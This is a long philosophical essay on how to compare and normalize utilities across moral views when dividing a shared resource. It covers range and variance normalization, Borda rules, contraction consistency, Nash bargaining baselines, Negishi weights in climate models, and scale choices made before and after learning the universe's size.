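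The choice of scale also affects how much risk to take with the future. Forethought compares two options under three utilitarian views, one with no limits on value, one with only an upper limit, and one with both upper and lower limits. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, with the rest split evenly between extinction and a near-best future. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is set equal on every view, the safe option is far better. Under variance normalization it is only slightly better. If the views are instead compared in pairs, by looking for values on which they agree, the ambitious option is much better.

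Some divisions don't depend on the scale. Under an arrangement called "stratified utopia", familiar human values shape the region near Earth, while more exotic values, such as maximizing total wellbeing, shape distant galaxies. Suppose that nearby resources matter 100 times as much as distant ones on the familiar values, and that the reverse is true on the exotic values. If x is the exotic values' share of nearby resources and y is their share of distant ones, the utilities are

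familiar: 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

exotic: x + 100y

Splitting both kinds of resource equally gives each side a utility of 50.5. Giving all the nearby resources to the familiar values and all the distant ones to the exotic values gives each side 100. If we multiply the familiar values' utilities by k, this second division has the largest total utility for every k between 0.01 and 100, so people could disagree about the stakes by a factor of 10,000 and still agree on the division. But in the running example, where both views value the same resource, changing k from 0.5 to 2 reduced the diminishing view's share from 100% to 6.25%.

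The arrangement works only if each side cares little about the other's region. Forethought notes that, on some environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve. People with these values would object to almost any use of the distant galaxies.

Even a view that is easy to satisfy with good things can be very sensitive to bad ones. Forethought describes views that limit how much value good things can add and count bad things separately. If common-sense utopia around one star is at least half as good as possible on such a view, and bad things count symmetrically, a civilization spread across 10^22 stars fails to be mostly great if just one part in 10^22 of it is bad. Someone with this view might be content with a single star system as their own share, yet care intensely about what the linear view's supporters do with the rest.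 To weigh that objection against the value the linear view would lose, the two sides would again need k.

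## Which options set the scale

Under range normalization, the linear view lost its whole share once its scale had to include a terrible use of the resource that nobody had proposed. The diminishing view can lose influence in the same way. Suppose someone could use the resource to cause a catastrophe instead of dividing it, though nobody would choose to. On the scale where getting nothing is 0 and getting the whole resource is 1, the diminishing view rates the catastrophe at −9 and the linear view rates it at 0.

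The diminishing view's utilities now span 10 units instead of 1, so range normalization makes k = 10 and the view's share falls from 25% to 0.25%. If the catastrophe's utility on this view were −99, the share would be 0.0025%.

Variance normalization has a similar effect, but the size depends on how much the catastrophe counts. Give it 1% of the measure and spread the other 99% evenly over the possible splits. The standard deviation of the diminishing view's utilities rises from 0.236 to 0.99, while the linear view's hardly changes. This makes k about 3.4, and the diminishing view's share falls from 37.5% to about 2.2%. Other measures give other shares:

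| Measure of the catastrophe | Share of the diminishing view under equal variances |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% |
| 0.01% | 32.1% |
| 0.1% | 14.0% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 0.3% |

Anyone who uses these rules therefore has to decide whether the catastrophe belongs on the list of options, and users of variance normalization also have to decide how much weight to give it.

### The menu or everything possible

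A narrow rule sets a new scale for each decision, using only the options available in it. A broad rule uses a single scale for every decision a person might face. The terms come from Amartya Sen. Under narrow range normalization, the diminishing view keeps its 25% unless someone can cause the catastrophe. If a broad rule pools every conceivable option, the view gets 0.25% even when nobody can cause the catastrophe.

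*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes a milder broad rule. It takes the range or variance within each set of options that the person might face, averages these figures weighted by each set's probability, and makes the averages equal across value systems. If the catastrophe is available in one decision out of a hundred, the diminishing view's average range is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09, while the linear view's is still 1. The diminishing view gets 21% whether or not the catastrophe is available. One reason not to pool all options is that, on many moral views, an option's value depends on what else one could have done.

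In 2020, MacAskill and Ord tentatively preferred narrow rules in their book with Bykvist, but preferred broad ones in their article with Cotton-Barratt.

The article's more important reason is that decisions differ in their stakes. A lie, for example, can matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. A narrow rule can't represent this because it gives both theories the same range or variance in every decision. In the book, MacAskill and colleagues reply that they use these rules only for theories that have no common scale. For such theories, no fact makes the lie matter more on one than on the other, so a narrow rule doesn't misrepresent the stakes. Someone who thinks the stakes really differ, but normalizes anyway to stop one theory from dominating, can't give this reply.

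The book's case for narrow rules is mostly practical. To use a broad Borda rule, a person would have to know what fraction of all possible options rank below the one she is considering, and it is hard to see how she could even estimate this. A narrow rule uses only the options in front of her, which she can at least list. MacAskill and colleagues also think narrow rules work better when a slight credence in an incomparable theory could leave the whole calculation undefined.

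Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors concede that broad rules are much harder to apply, but they reply that they are looking for a criterion of correct action, which is separate from a procedure people can follow. That distinction may be fair in ethics, but parties dividing resources need to calculate their shares.

### A losing candidate changes the winner

The article's other objection to narrow rules concerns consistency, and a case from the book illustrates it. Jason, a manager at a sales company, has to hire one of three candidates. A is a single mother with no other prospect of work, B is a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and C is a young Black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason divides his credence between three moral views:

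| View | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B |

Borda scoring, which counts the candidates ranked below each one, gives totals of 100 for A, 90 for B and 110 for C, so Jason should hire C. If A withdraws, Jason should hire B instead, because two of the views, with 60% of the credence between them, rank B above C. The choice between B and C therefore depends on whether A is available, even though Jason would not hire A either way.

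This violates contraction consistency, which requires that removing losing options not change the winners. A broad rule can satisfy this condition because the scores stay the same when an option is removed.

The same three rankings also produce a cycle when Jason considers the candidates two at a time. He should prefer B to C by 60 to 40, C to A by 70 to 30, and A to B by 70 to 30. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prove that every narrow statistical rule, including range and variance normalization, allows such cycles. Their example is the hiring case with two of the labels swapped. With only two options, all these rules follow the side with more credence, so decisions can cycle just as majority votes can.

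Cyclical preferences are dangerous because someone who has them might pay a little for each swap and end up where she started, with less money. MacAskill and colleagues doubt the force of such arguments, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed's view that a person can regulate herself to avoid this loss. Gustafsson replies that she can't if she reasons backwards, even minimally, from what she will do later. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious the violation of contraction consistency is. They think a reader could reasonably switch to a broad rule because of it, but they consider the problems of broad rules more serious.

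### Choices that are worse on every theory

Gustafsson has a sharper objection, which doesn't need a cycle. In his example, you have 50% credence in each of two theories, and you know that a new paper will soon raise your credence in one of them to 60%, but you don't know which. You will then have to choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that the paper supports and 1 on the other, and a cautious option, worth 4 on both.

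Whichever theory gains, narrow versions of the Borda rule, range normalization and variance normalization all tell you to be bold, because there are only two options and the theory with 60% prefers the bold one. Now suppose that one of the theories is true. Given that, the chance that the paper supports it is 60%, so a plan of always being bold has an expected value on that theory of

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4

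Always being cautious is worth 4. The same calculation applies to the other theory. You therefore know in advance, without comparing the two theories' units, that following the rule is worse in expectation whichever theory is true.

The stakes in this case depend on what the paper argues, which is odd. Gustafsson gets the same result in a longer version where a separate random event determines which theory has more at stake.

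Gustafsson considers two ways of widening the set of options, and both have problems. The first is to include every possible option, but there seem to be infinitely many. An option's Borda score can then become infinity minus infinity, and theories such as total utilitarianism have no best option and no defined variance. The second is to include all the plans available at the start, which makes range normalization and the Borda rule favour the cautious plan. But then what you should do after reading the paper depends partly on what you could have done if it had argued the opposite, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that options you can no longer reach should matter.

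Even an arbitrary exchange rate between the theories avoids the trouble, as long as it is fixed. Suppose you always count one unit on the second theory as worth ten on the first. You will then be cautious if the paper supports the first theory and bold if it supports the second. This plan is worth 2.8 on the first theory and 4.6 on the second. It favours the second theory, but at least it isn't worse on both theories than caution. Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected moral value at some constant rate might be our best approach despite the arbitrariness.

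This result partly supports broad rules, because a broad scale that never changes is a constant exchange rate. It doesn't show which constant rate to use.

### When the weights depend on the option

The weights have to stay constant too. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study machines that adjust their credence in a theory to the circumstances. A robot with little time to think, for example, may have good reason to rely less on a theory that requires predicting distant consequences. The machines adjust their credence separately for each action, since a theory may be reliable about one action but not another.

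In their example, a firefighting robot again has to choose between two rooms, this time with scarce insulin on the left and an unconscious patient on the right. The robot consults act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, and two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in new ones:

| Theory | Value of left | Weight for left | Value of right | Weight for right |
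|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |

Both theories rate the left-hand room higher by 1. Yet the weighted total is 2.2 for the left-hand room and 2.61 for the right-hand room, so the robot goes right. It would go left if either set of weights were applied to both rooms. Szabo and Modgil prove that two simple ways of adjusting credences to context can each override such a unanimous judgment when combined with maximizing expected choice-worthiness.

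They don't think this is necessarily a defect. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. By their account, the University of California, Berkeley admitted women at a higher rate than men in each department but at a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people.

The comparison is imperfect because an admission rate has a real zero, while the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. If we subtract 3 from both of two-level utilitarianism's values, its ranking of the rooms and the gap between their values stay the same, but the totals become 1 for the left-hand room and 0 for the right-hand one, so the robot now goes left. When the weights vary from option to option, the result therefore depends on how we compare levels of value as well as units, and normalizing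 the range or the variance doesn't give us a way to compare levels.

### Two ways to flick a switch

So far, the list of options has changed because something became possible or stopped being possible. Some rules also give different results when the same possibilities are described in more or less detail.

MacAskill and colleagues show this with a runaway train about to hit five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first and the other two equal. She has the remaining 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks doing nothing first, flicking second and pushing last.

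The Borda rule favours flicking the switch. But suppose Sophie notices that the switch can go to the left or to the right, with the same effect, and lists these as two options:

| Option | Score with one way of flicking | Score with two ways |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 60 |
| Flick the switch | 50 | 50 each |
| Push the man | −90 | −160 |

She should now do nothing and let five people die, because the switch can move in two directions. Doing nothing ranks above one more option than before on both Kantian theories, which together have 60% of the credence.

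Variance normalization is also sensitive to duplicate options. In the running example, suppose every split that gives the diminishing view less than half has two legal forms and every other split has one. If each form counts as a separate option, the diminishing view's share falls from 37.5% to 34.9%. If the splits above half have two forms instead, its share rises to 39.9%.

MacAskill and colleagues fix this, at Cotton-Barratt's suggestion, by using a measure instead of counting options. If doing nothing, flicking and pushing each have a measure of 1/3, then flicking left and flicking right share flicking's 1/3. The scores no longer change when Sophie describes the switch more finely, and neither does a variance calculated with the measure. The Borda rule can also then handle infinitely many options, since their measures can still add up to 1.

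Gustafsson points out that this solves the problem when an option is divided, but not when a duplicate is added. Suppose Sophie finds a second switch that does exactly what the first does. Under a narrow rule, the second switch is a new option with its own measure. The two switches together then have more weight than the first had alone, and if the second has more than half the weight of the first, Sophie should again do nothing. It seems absurd that finding another way to save the five could make it wrong to save them.

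### Who chooses the measure

Variance normalization requires a measure over the possible splits of the resource. Treating every split as equally likely also treats every utility level on the linear view as equally likely, because a party's utility on that view is its share, so this measure is less neutral than it looks. One could just as well treat every level of satisfaction on the diminishing view as equally likely. Variance normalization then gives a k of about 0.97, and the diminishing view gets 26.7% of the resource instead of 37.5%. Oddly, each view does better under the measure that is uniform on the other's scale.

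Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors propose using the decision-maker's fundamental prior to set the scale. This is the credence she would give to each option before she had any evidence. Her current credences would be easier to find out, but they change as she learns and acts, and the scale would change with them. She might then have to choose one option knowing she would later wish she had chosen another. On some views of probability, the fundamental prior is just a fact about her psychology, while on others, rationality limits what it can be. The article doesn't choose between these views.

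Gustafsson finds it implausible that what someone ought to do now depends on her past priors. He also cites the economist Marcus Pivato, who complains that the measure is an addition the theory needs to work and has no independent justification.

Parties who share a resource face the further difficulty that they may have different priors. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors reply that this problem is not special to their rule. When people disagree about probabilities, no group preference can be both coherent and faithful to everything its members agree on, so anyone who combines preferences already has to assume a single set of probabilities. That is true, but agreeing how likely rain is differs from agreeing how much a catastrophe nobody would choose should count. In the table at the start of this section, the second judgment moves the diminishing view's share from over a third to almost nothing.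 (A party could also try to shift the scale by adding false options on purpose.)

A reader commenting on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests a measure that needs no prior, which is to pick a value system at random and take the option it ranks highest. In the running example, this assigns a measure of 1/2 to each of two options, giving everything to one view or everything to the other. The two views then have the same standard deviation, so k = 1 and the diminishing view gets 25%, as it did under range normalization. The catastrophe has no effect because neither view ranks it highest. Compromises are excluded for the same reason, so the measure discards the information about intermediate options that was the main advantage of variance over range.

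### What range normalization gets right

Range normalization doesn't need a measure over the options. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison* compares it with methods that equalize the variance, the mean absolute difference, the mean-to-best gap or the worst-to-mean gap, and finds that only range normalization is never affected by adding copies of existing options.

Range normalization also passes the essay's test with ink of different colours, which variance and the mean absolute difference fail. The failure grows with the number of colours. If the ink before the decision about the park could be any of a hundred equally likely colours, and all plans count equally, the scale of the value system that cares about the park becomes ten times as large. Giving very little weight to plans that depend on ink would reduce the effect, but someone would first have to decide that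 ink is irrelevant.

Under all five rules, the ranking of two options can depend on what other options are included, and range normalization is particularly sensitive to a catastrophic one. The same reader objects that this rule lets extremely remote possibilities affect behaviour, and would prefer to give a dollar the same value on every theory. Armstrong replies that his version uses the best and worst expected results of policies an agent can follow, not the best and worst things that could ever happen. This helps only when nobody can bring about the extreme for certain. For example, if the worst available policy carries a 1% chance of the catastrophe and otherwise leaves the diminishing view with nothing, its expected utility on that view is −0.09. The range is then 1.09, and the diminishing view gets 21% instead of 0.25%.

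### Two conditions that cannot both hold

Peitler and Schlag trace the choice between narrow and broad scales to Arrow's impossibility theorem. They begin with Harsanyi's assumptions and the requirement that the group's ranking treat everyone alike. They then consider two restrictions on the information that the ranking may use:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of the options on the menu doesn't depend on what people think of options that are not on it.
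- Menu independence: removing an option from the menu doesn't change how the group ranks the rest.

Arrow stated independence of irrelevant alternatives explicitly but assumed menu independence without naming it. No rule satisfies both along with the other requirements, so Peitler and Schlag relax one at a time, by as little as they can. If they relax menu independence, the only possible rule is to normalize each person's range over the menu and add up the results. Relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives instead leads to the same rule, except that the range is taken over all possible options. The proofs assume at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people.

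Both conditions survive in a weaker form. Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable to a set of others if, for each person, some lottery over the others is exactly as good as that option. Comparable options still can't affect the ranking. In the narrow theorem, the ranking stays the same when a comparable option is dropped from the menu. In the broad theorem, it stays the same when people change their minds about a comparable option outside the menu, provided the option remains comparable. In the running example, one more split of the resource is comparable to the splits already listed, since each view rates it between the best and worst of them. The catastrophe is not comparable, because no lottery over the splits is as bad as −9 on the diminishing view. Under the theorems, then, extreme options can set the scale but intermediate ones can't. A defender of variance normalization would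 reject this restriction on intermediate options.

Peitler and Schlag give examples that cast doubt on each condition. In their kindergarten case, one plan gives four children an extra toy each but lets a fifth child die, and the other plan saves the fifth child. If only these two plans count, each child's preference between them spans the full range, and the plan with the extra toys wins by four to one. Peitler and Schlag then add, for each of the other four children, a possibility in which that child dies instead. These possibilities can't be chosen, but they show how little a toy matters compared with a life, and the plan that saves the child now wins. Independence of irrelevant alternatives rules out using this information.

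One argument against menu independence uses an example from Sen. A guest may prefer taking no fruit to taking the last apple in the basket, but prefer taking an apple if there are two. Adding an apple reverses her ranking of the same two acts, and this is not irrational. Similarly, what counts as a fair share may depend on what is available to share.

The two rules can disagree about ordinary policy. In Peitler and Schlag's example, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, and the government could make it charge everyone $30. The change would cost the students $7,500 and benefit the adults by $18,750. Under the broad rule, with all prices from zero upwards possible, the students' normalized utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.06 and the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, so with equal numbers of students and adults, the rule favors separate prices. The narrow rule considers only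 the two policies, so the change lowers the students' normalized utility by one unit and raises the adults' by one unit, and the policies tie.

Peitler and Schlag recommend the narrow rule for bargaining, where the parties want a fair share of what is achievable and can ignore options that some of them would never accept. They recommend the broad rule for governments, which often decide policies one at a time and need those decisions to be consistent. They advise choosing only between these two rules, because planners who could tailor the set of relevant options to each case could justify almost any decision.

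Two parties who divide the resource once, by agreement, are bargaining, so they can leave out the catastrophe, and the diminishing view gets 25%. Parties who expect to govern a long future together are closer to the government's situation. They have more reason to use a broad rule, but to use one they must first agree on which catastrophes count as possible.

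## Where gains are measured from

Bargaining theory measures each party's gains from a baseline, which is what happens if the parties fail to agree. That baseline may be a catastrophe, so leaving the catastrophe off the list of options doesn't always remove it from the bargain.

Once the scale is fixed, the baseline doesn't affect which division maximizes the sum of utilities, because adding a constant to one view's utilities raises every total by the same amount. But it does affect the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of gains. If gains are measured from receiving nothing, the Nash solution gives the view with diminishing returns a third of the resource. Adding 1 to each of that view's gains changes the product to (1 − y)(√y + 1), where y is its share, and this is largest when y is one ninth. The view gets less because it now counts as gaining a lot from any agreement.

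The pattern is simplest with two linear views. If their baselines are a and b and the first view gets x, the product is

(x − a) × (1 − x − b)

The two gains always add up to 1 − a − b, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each view therefore gets its baseline plus half of what is left:

| First view's baseline | Second view's baseline | Division |
|---|---|---|
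| 0 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 75% and 25% |
| 0 | −1 | 100% and 0% |

In the last row, the first party can threaten an outcome that it rates at 0 and the second party rates at −1. Escaping the threat is worth 1 to the second party even if it gets no resources, and getting all the resources is worth 1 to the first. Because these gains are equal, the formula gives the first party everything, whether or not it would really carry out the threat.

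Maximizing a sum of normalized utilities is also vulnerable to threats if they affect the normalization. Armstrong worries in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that range normalization invites extortion because it counts the worst outcome. If both parties value the resource linearly, even a small threat can decide the whole division. When the second party rates the threatened outcome at −0.01, its range grows from 1 to 1.01 and its other normalized differences shrink by about 1%. The largest total then gives the first party the whole resource, while the Nash solution would give it 50.5%.

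### Choosing a baseline

When people bargain, the baseline is what would happen without a deal, which is at least partly a question of fact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no such fact to discover. They suggest choosing whichever baseline makes the method give satisfactory answers. Bargaining removes the need to choose k but requires choosing a baseline, which can matter just as much.

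One option is to measure gains from the status quo. If supporters of both views want more of the same resource and one side already holds 90% of it, no other division is better for both, so that side keeps its 90%. This baseline favours the side that holds more when the talks begin.

Another baseline is the expected result of a conflict. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild, racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. The winner would impose its values on the future. If each side's utility is 0 for losing and 100 for winning, and the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning, the baseline is 80 for them and 20 for the welfarists.

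A compromise can be better for both sides than fighting, because the welfarists could start with the animals the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Tomasik illustrates the available compromises with a curve that happens to match the running example, with the ecologists corresponding to the linear view and the welfarists to the diminishing view. The Nash solution gives the ecologists about 89 and the welfarists about 33, which is more than either would expect from fighting. In the running example, the diminishing view would then get 11.1% of the resource, compared with 36.9% if each side had even odds of winning.

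Tomasik accepts that such bargains reward power and sees no way to avoid this. The terms also depend on whether the odds reflect present or future strength. He thinks the movement against wild-animal suffering is likely to grow, so he would not settle early for small concessions, much as a founder might refuse to sell a young company.

Under some views, fighting for all the resources has a higher expected value than splitting them equally. If value rises with the square of the resources, and all of them are worth 1, then half are worth only 0.25, while an even chance of getting everything is worth 0.5. A guaranteed share would have to be at least 71% to match that chance. Under a linear view with the same odds, it would have to be at least 50%. These minimum shares total more than 100%, so no fixed division satisfies both views.

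Choosing a dictator at random resembles a conflict, except that each view's chance of winning equals its weight instead of its power. With equal weights, it also gives the diminishing view 36.9%. Threats have less effect here, because a dictator would do what it values most, which is rarely hurting the other side. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that this baseline is undefined if a theory has several options tied for best and the other theories rate those options differently.

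Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant instead measure gains from a baseline where each view owns a proportional share of the resource. This baseline best protects the view with diminishing returns, which gets 71% of its maximum utility from a guaranteed half of the resource but an expected 50% from a 50% chance of all of it.

Finally, the baseline could combine each theory's worst outcome, even if no single option is worst for all of them. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah has to choose between four grant applications. One of his theories counts the welfare of all species and the other only that of humans:

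| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals for migraine research | −50 | 0 |

Nobody would fund the last application, since the first is better on both theories. But if it counts towards the baseline, gains are measured from −50 on the all-species theory and 0 on the other. With equal credences, the cash grant then wins with a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project. Leaving out options that are worse on both theories raises the all-species baseline to 10. The cash grant's product falls to 0, and the disease project wins with 5 × 9 = 45. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take cases like this as a reason to set the baseline using only options that no other option beats on every theory.

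### Views that care most about suffering

"No resources" is an ambiguous starting point, though it sounds neutral, because it can mean that one party gets nothing or that nobody does. The two meanings are equivalent for the linear and diminishing views, whose utilities don't depend on what anyone else does with the resource. They differ for a view centred on preventing suffering.

Suppose that a suffering-focused view shares the resource with the linear view, and that any use by the linear view's supporters causes some suffering. If they use x, the result is worth x on the linear view and −x on the suffering-focused view. Extinction, which leaves everything unused, is worth 0 on both. This is the worst possible result on the linear view and the best on the suffering-focused view.

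The next table compares baselines under the Nash solution. The last row assumes that someone could use the whole resource to cause suffering. The suffering-focused view rates that outcome at −2, and the other views rate it at 0.

| Baseline | Diminishing view's share against the linear view | Linear view's share against the suffering-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 33.3% | 0% |
| Each party sees the other take everything | 33.3% | 50% |
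| Conflict with even odds, or a random dictator | 36.9% | 50% |
| Each party owns half | 50% | 50% |
| Worst possible outcome | 33.3% | 100% |

If gains are measured from extinction, any use of the resource is a loss on the suffering-focused view, so its supporters can veto every use. They lose entirely if gains are measured from the worst outcome instead, because even complete use by the other side then looks like a large gain on their view.

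The baseline matters less when safeguards against suffering sacrifice little of the resource's value. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have controlled, in exchange for others using slightly less efficient methods that cause no suffering. If such methods reduce the value of the resource on the linear view by 10%, the Nash solution applies them everywhere for all the baselines in the table except extinction. With extinction as the baseline, the product is zero whatever the parties do, but safeguards still give the linear view 0.9 without making the other view worse off. The Nash solution starts to drop the safeguards only when the worst outcome falls below −9. At −10, it drops them for half of the resource.

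### A random policy or a random dictator

Armstrong uses a starting point to scale utilities that are then added, rather than to measure gains that are then multiplied. He had favoured equalizing the gap between a random policy and the best one, but in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* he explains why he became dissatisfied with this. A random policy might mean random actions or random outcomes, and copying an option makes that option more likely to be picked. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another to none, it is unclear how to count them. A random policy also includes options that no party would consider.

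He therefore replaces it with the random dictator, dividing each utility function by the gap between its maximum and its expected value when a randomly chosen dictator decides. With equal weights, the linear and diminishing views both have an expected utility of 0.5 under this lottery, so both gaps are 0.5 and k = 1. The diminishing view gets 25% of the resource, compared with 36.9% when the same lottery is the baseline of a Nash bargain. Its utility is then √0.25 = 0.5, the same as its expected utility under the lottery. The linear view's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so it receives all the benefit of agreeing.

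The rule can still select compromises. Suppose each of several parties rates its own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.5 and everything else at 0. With n parties, the shared choice scores n/2 in total and each favourite scores 1, so the compromise wins when there are more than two parties.

Armstrong's main worry is that large parties count twice. If two directly opposed views have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the lottery gives the heavier one 90% of its maximum on average, so its gap is 0.1 and the other's is 0.9. Dividing by the gaps scales up the heavier view's utilities nine times as much, and the weights then multiply them by nine again, so it counts 81 times as much as the other. The same thing happens if ten parties have equal weight and nine of them agree. Taking square roots of the weights might help, but Armstrong thinks the obvious repairs make the result jump when a weight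 approaches zero or two utility functions become identical.

### Equal value for one more unit

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested a different scale in the discussion of *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, one on which an extra dollar is worth the same under every theory. The scale would then depend on choices people face rather than on remote disasters. Since money hardly matters under some theories, he proposed replacing the dollar with a small fraction of everything a person owns.

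Armstrong objected that the value of one more dollar describes a utility function at a single point, so two nearly identical functions could get very different scales. Christiano replied that most real decisions are about small changes, and that diminishing returns connect the value of a dollar to the shape of the whole function. He then found a more serious flaw, which the running example shows.

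Suppose the diminishing view starts with a share s. As with an anchor between two moral theories, matching the value of one more unit there makes s the best share. That value is 1/(2√s) on the diminishing view and 1 on the linear view, so dividing each utility function by it gives a total of

(1 − y) + 2√s × √y

At the starting split, where y = s, the total is 1 + s. Subtracting the total for any other y leaves

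s + y − 2√s√y = (√s − √y)²

A square is never negative, so no division is better than the starting one. The same holds for any two views with constant or diminishing returns. The rule has made the two marginal values equal at the starting split, so moving a little of the resource changes nothing. Moving more takes from a view whose losses grow and gives to one whose gains shrink.

With equal weights, then, the rule returns the split it started from, but with unequal weights it can do worse by repeatedly cutting one theory's share. Christiano considered a theory whose utility is the logarithm of the money spent on it. When its funding falls, an extra dollar adds more utility, so the rule scales its utilities down and its funding falls again. Suppose this theory has a weight of 0.4 and a linear theory has 0.6. Each time the scale is reset, the logarithmic theory keeps two thirds of its funding.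 If it starts with half of the money, it has less than 1% after ten resets.

A theory counts for more as it receives more, the opposite of what Christiano had assumed. Another of his suggestions, equalizing the gap between each theory's best outcome and the actual one, has the same flaw. In the running example, this rule leaves the diminishing view's share unchanged at 44.4%, but one round raises a share of 50% to 73% and lowers a share of 40% to 30%. If the gap is instead measured from a default up to the actual outcome, a theory does count for less as it gains, which leads back to the Nash solution. Christiano still thought that equal value per dollar could be useful for learning what a person wants, but not for moral uncertainty.

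### Negishi weights in climate economics

Climate economists have used a version of this rule for decades. They model how far each region should cut emissions by maximizing a sum of regional utilities. The models usually assume that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so without further constraints, maximizing the sum would mean moving income from rich regions to poor ones until incomes were equal. Many modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi.

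*Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton 2010) describes how modellers set these weights. They first run the model without weights and without trade or transfers between regions. For each period, they then weight each region's utility by the inverse of the utility one more dollar would add there, and run the model again. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 20 times as much utility for someone who consumes $3,000 a year as for someone who consumes $60,000. The Negishi weights make the richer person's utility count 20 times as much, so an extra dollar adds the same amount to the weighted total whichever person receives it.

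Stanton objects that this freezes the existing distribution of income. She also finds it inconsistent, because the models count a dollar as worth less to future generations on the assumption that those generations will be richer, but don't apply the same reasoning between rich and poor regions today.

*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (Lang, 2025) discusses two common defences of Negishi weights. The first comes from William Nordhaus, whose RICE model uses them. He treats the maximization as a way to calculate what markets would do, with no moral force if the starting distribution is unacceptable. The second is that, under standard assumptions, the Negishi solution is the only efficient outcome that requires no transfers between regions. This defends the calculation, but not using it to recommend who should get what.

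The other defence is that governments can choose an efficient climate policy first and correct the distribution separately. Lang replies that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on the distribution, because people's willingness to pay for cuts varies with their income. If large transfers are politically impossible, he thinks modellers should treat that as a constraint and still give everyone's welfare equal weight. In a shared-resource problem, what a party already holds could likewise limit which divisions are possible without affecting how much its gains should count.

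The weights affect policy even when transfers are ruled out. In Lang's simulations with RICE, weighting everyone equally raises the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. If prices can differ between regions, total emissions are 21% lower under equal weighting than under Negishi weights. The uniform price rises mainly because Africa, the poorest region, suffers the most from additional warming and has the fastest population growth. Equal weighting wouldn't always lead to stricter policy, since the result depends on how damages and the costs of cutting emissions vary between regions.

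Anyone who measures gains from existing ownership still has to specify who owns what. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) shows that a right to pollute, under which those who benefit from cuts pay for them, leads to different weights than a right to be free of pollution, under which polluters pay. Both outcomes are efficient, and Negishi weights implicitly mix the two kinds of right. Parties dividing distant galaxies would face a harder version of this problem, because nobody owns the galaxies yet.

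### Before and after learning the size of the universe

The parties may also have to choose a starting point in time. In a comment on *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about decision theory, asked what happens if the parties fix the scale before they know how large the universe is. A total utilitarian values each additional happy life as much as the last, so cares far more about a large universe than a small one. Dai argued that nearly all effort will go to total utilitarianism if the universe turns out larger than expected, and almost none if it turns out smaller.

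The linear view can stand in for total utilitarianism. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the resource has size 1 and a 10% chance that it has size 100. If the parties wait until they know, range normalization and the random dictator rule both give the diminishing view 25% in either case. If they fix the scale beforehand, the linear view's expected range is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The diminishing view's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. This makes k about 0.174, and the best amount for the diminishing view is 8.2 units, or everything there is if the resource is smaller than that:

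| | Scale fixed after learning the size | Scale fixed before |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing view's share if the size is 1 | 25% | 100% |
| Diminishing view's share if the size is 100 | 25% | 8.2% |
| Linear view's expected utility | 8.18 | 9.18 |
| Diminishing view's expected utility | 0.95 | 1.19 |

Both views do better in expectation under the earlier agreement. The linear view gives up the small universe, which has little value on that view, for more of the large one, although it ends up with nothing nine times out of ten.

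Armstrong first responded by setting a separate scale for each possible universe size. That restores the 25% shares, but both views lose the benefit of the trade. He noted that it also gives total utilitarianism less weight in large universes, and he asked for a better solution.

The case is harder if the parties never made the earlier agreement. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai considers a total utilitarian who learns that our universe offers far fewer resources than others might have. She might reason that she should have traded away influence here for influence in larger universes, and so should act as if she had. Dai allows that she may reject this argument on the grounds that nobody made the deal and that giving up her share now gets her nothing. But someone who will always reason this way after learning the universe's size can't rely on such trades beforehand, even when they would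 benefit every view she takes seriously.

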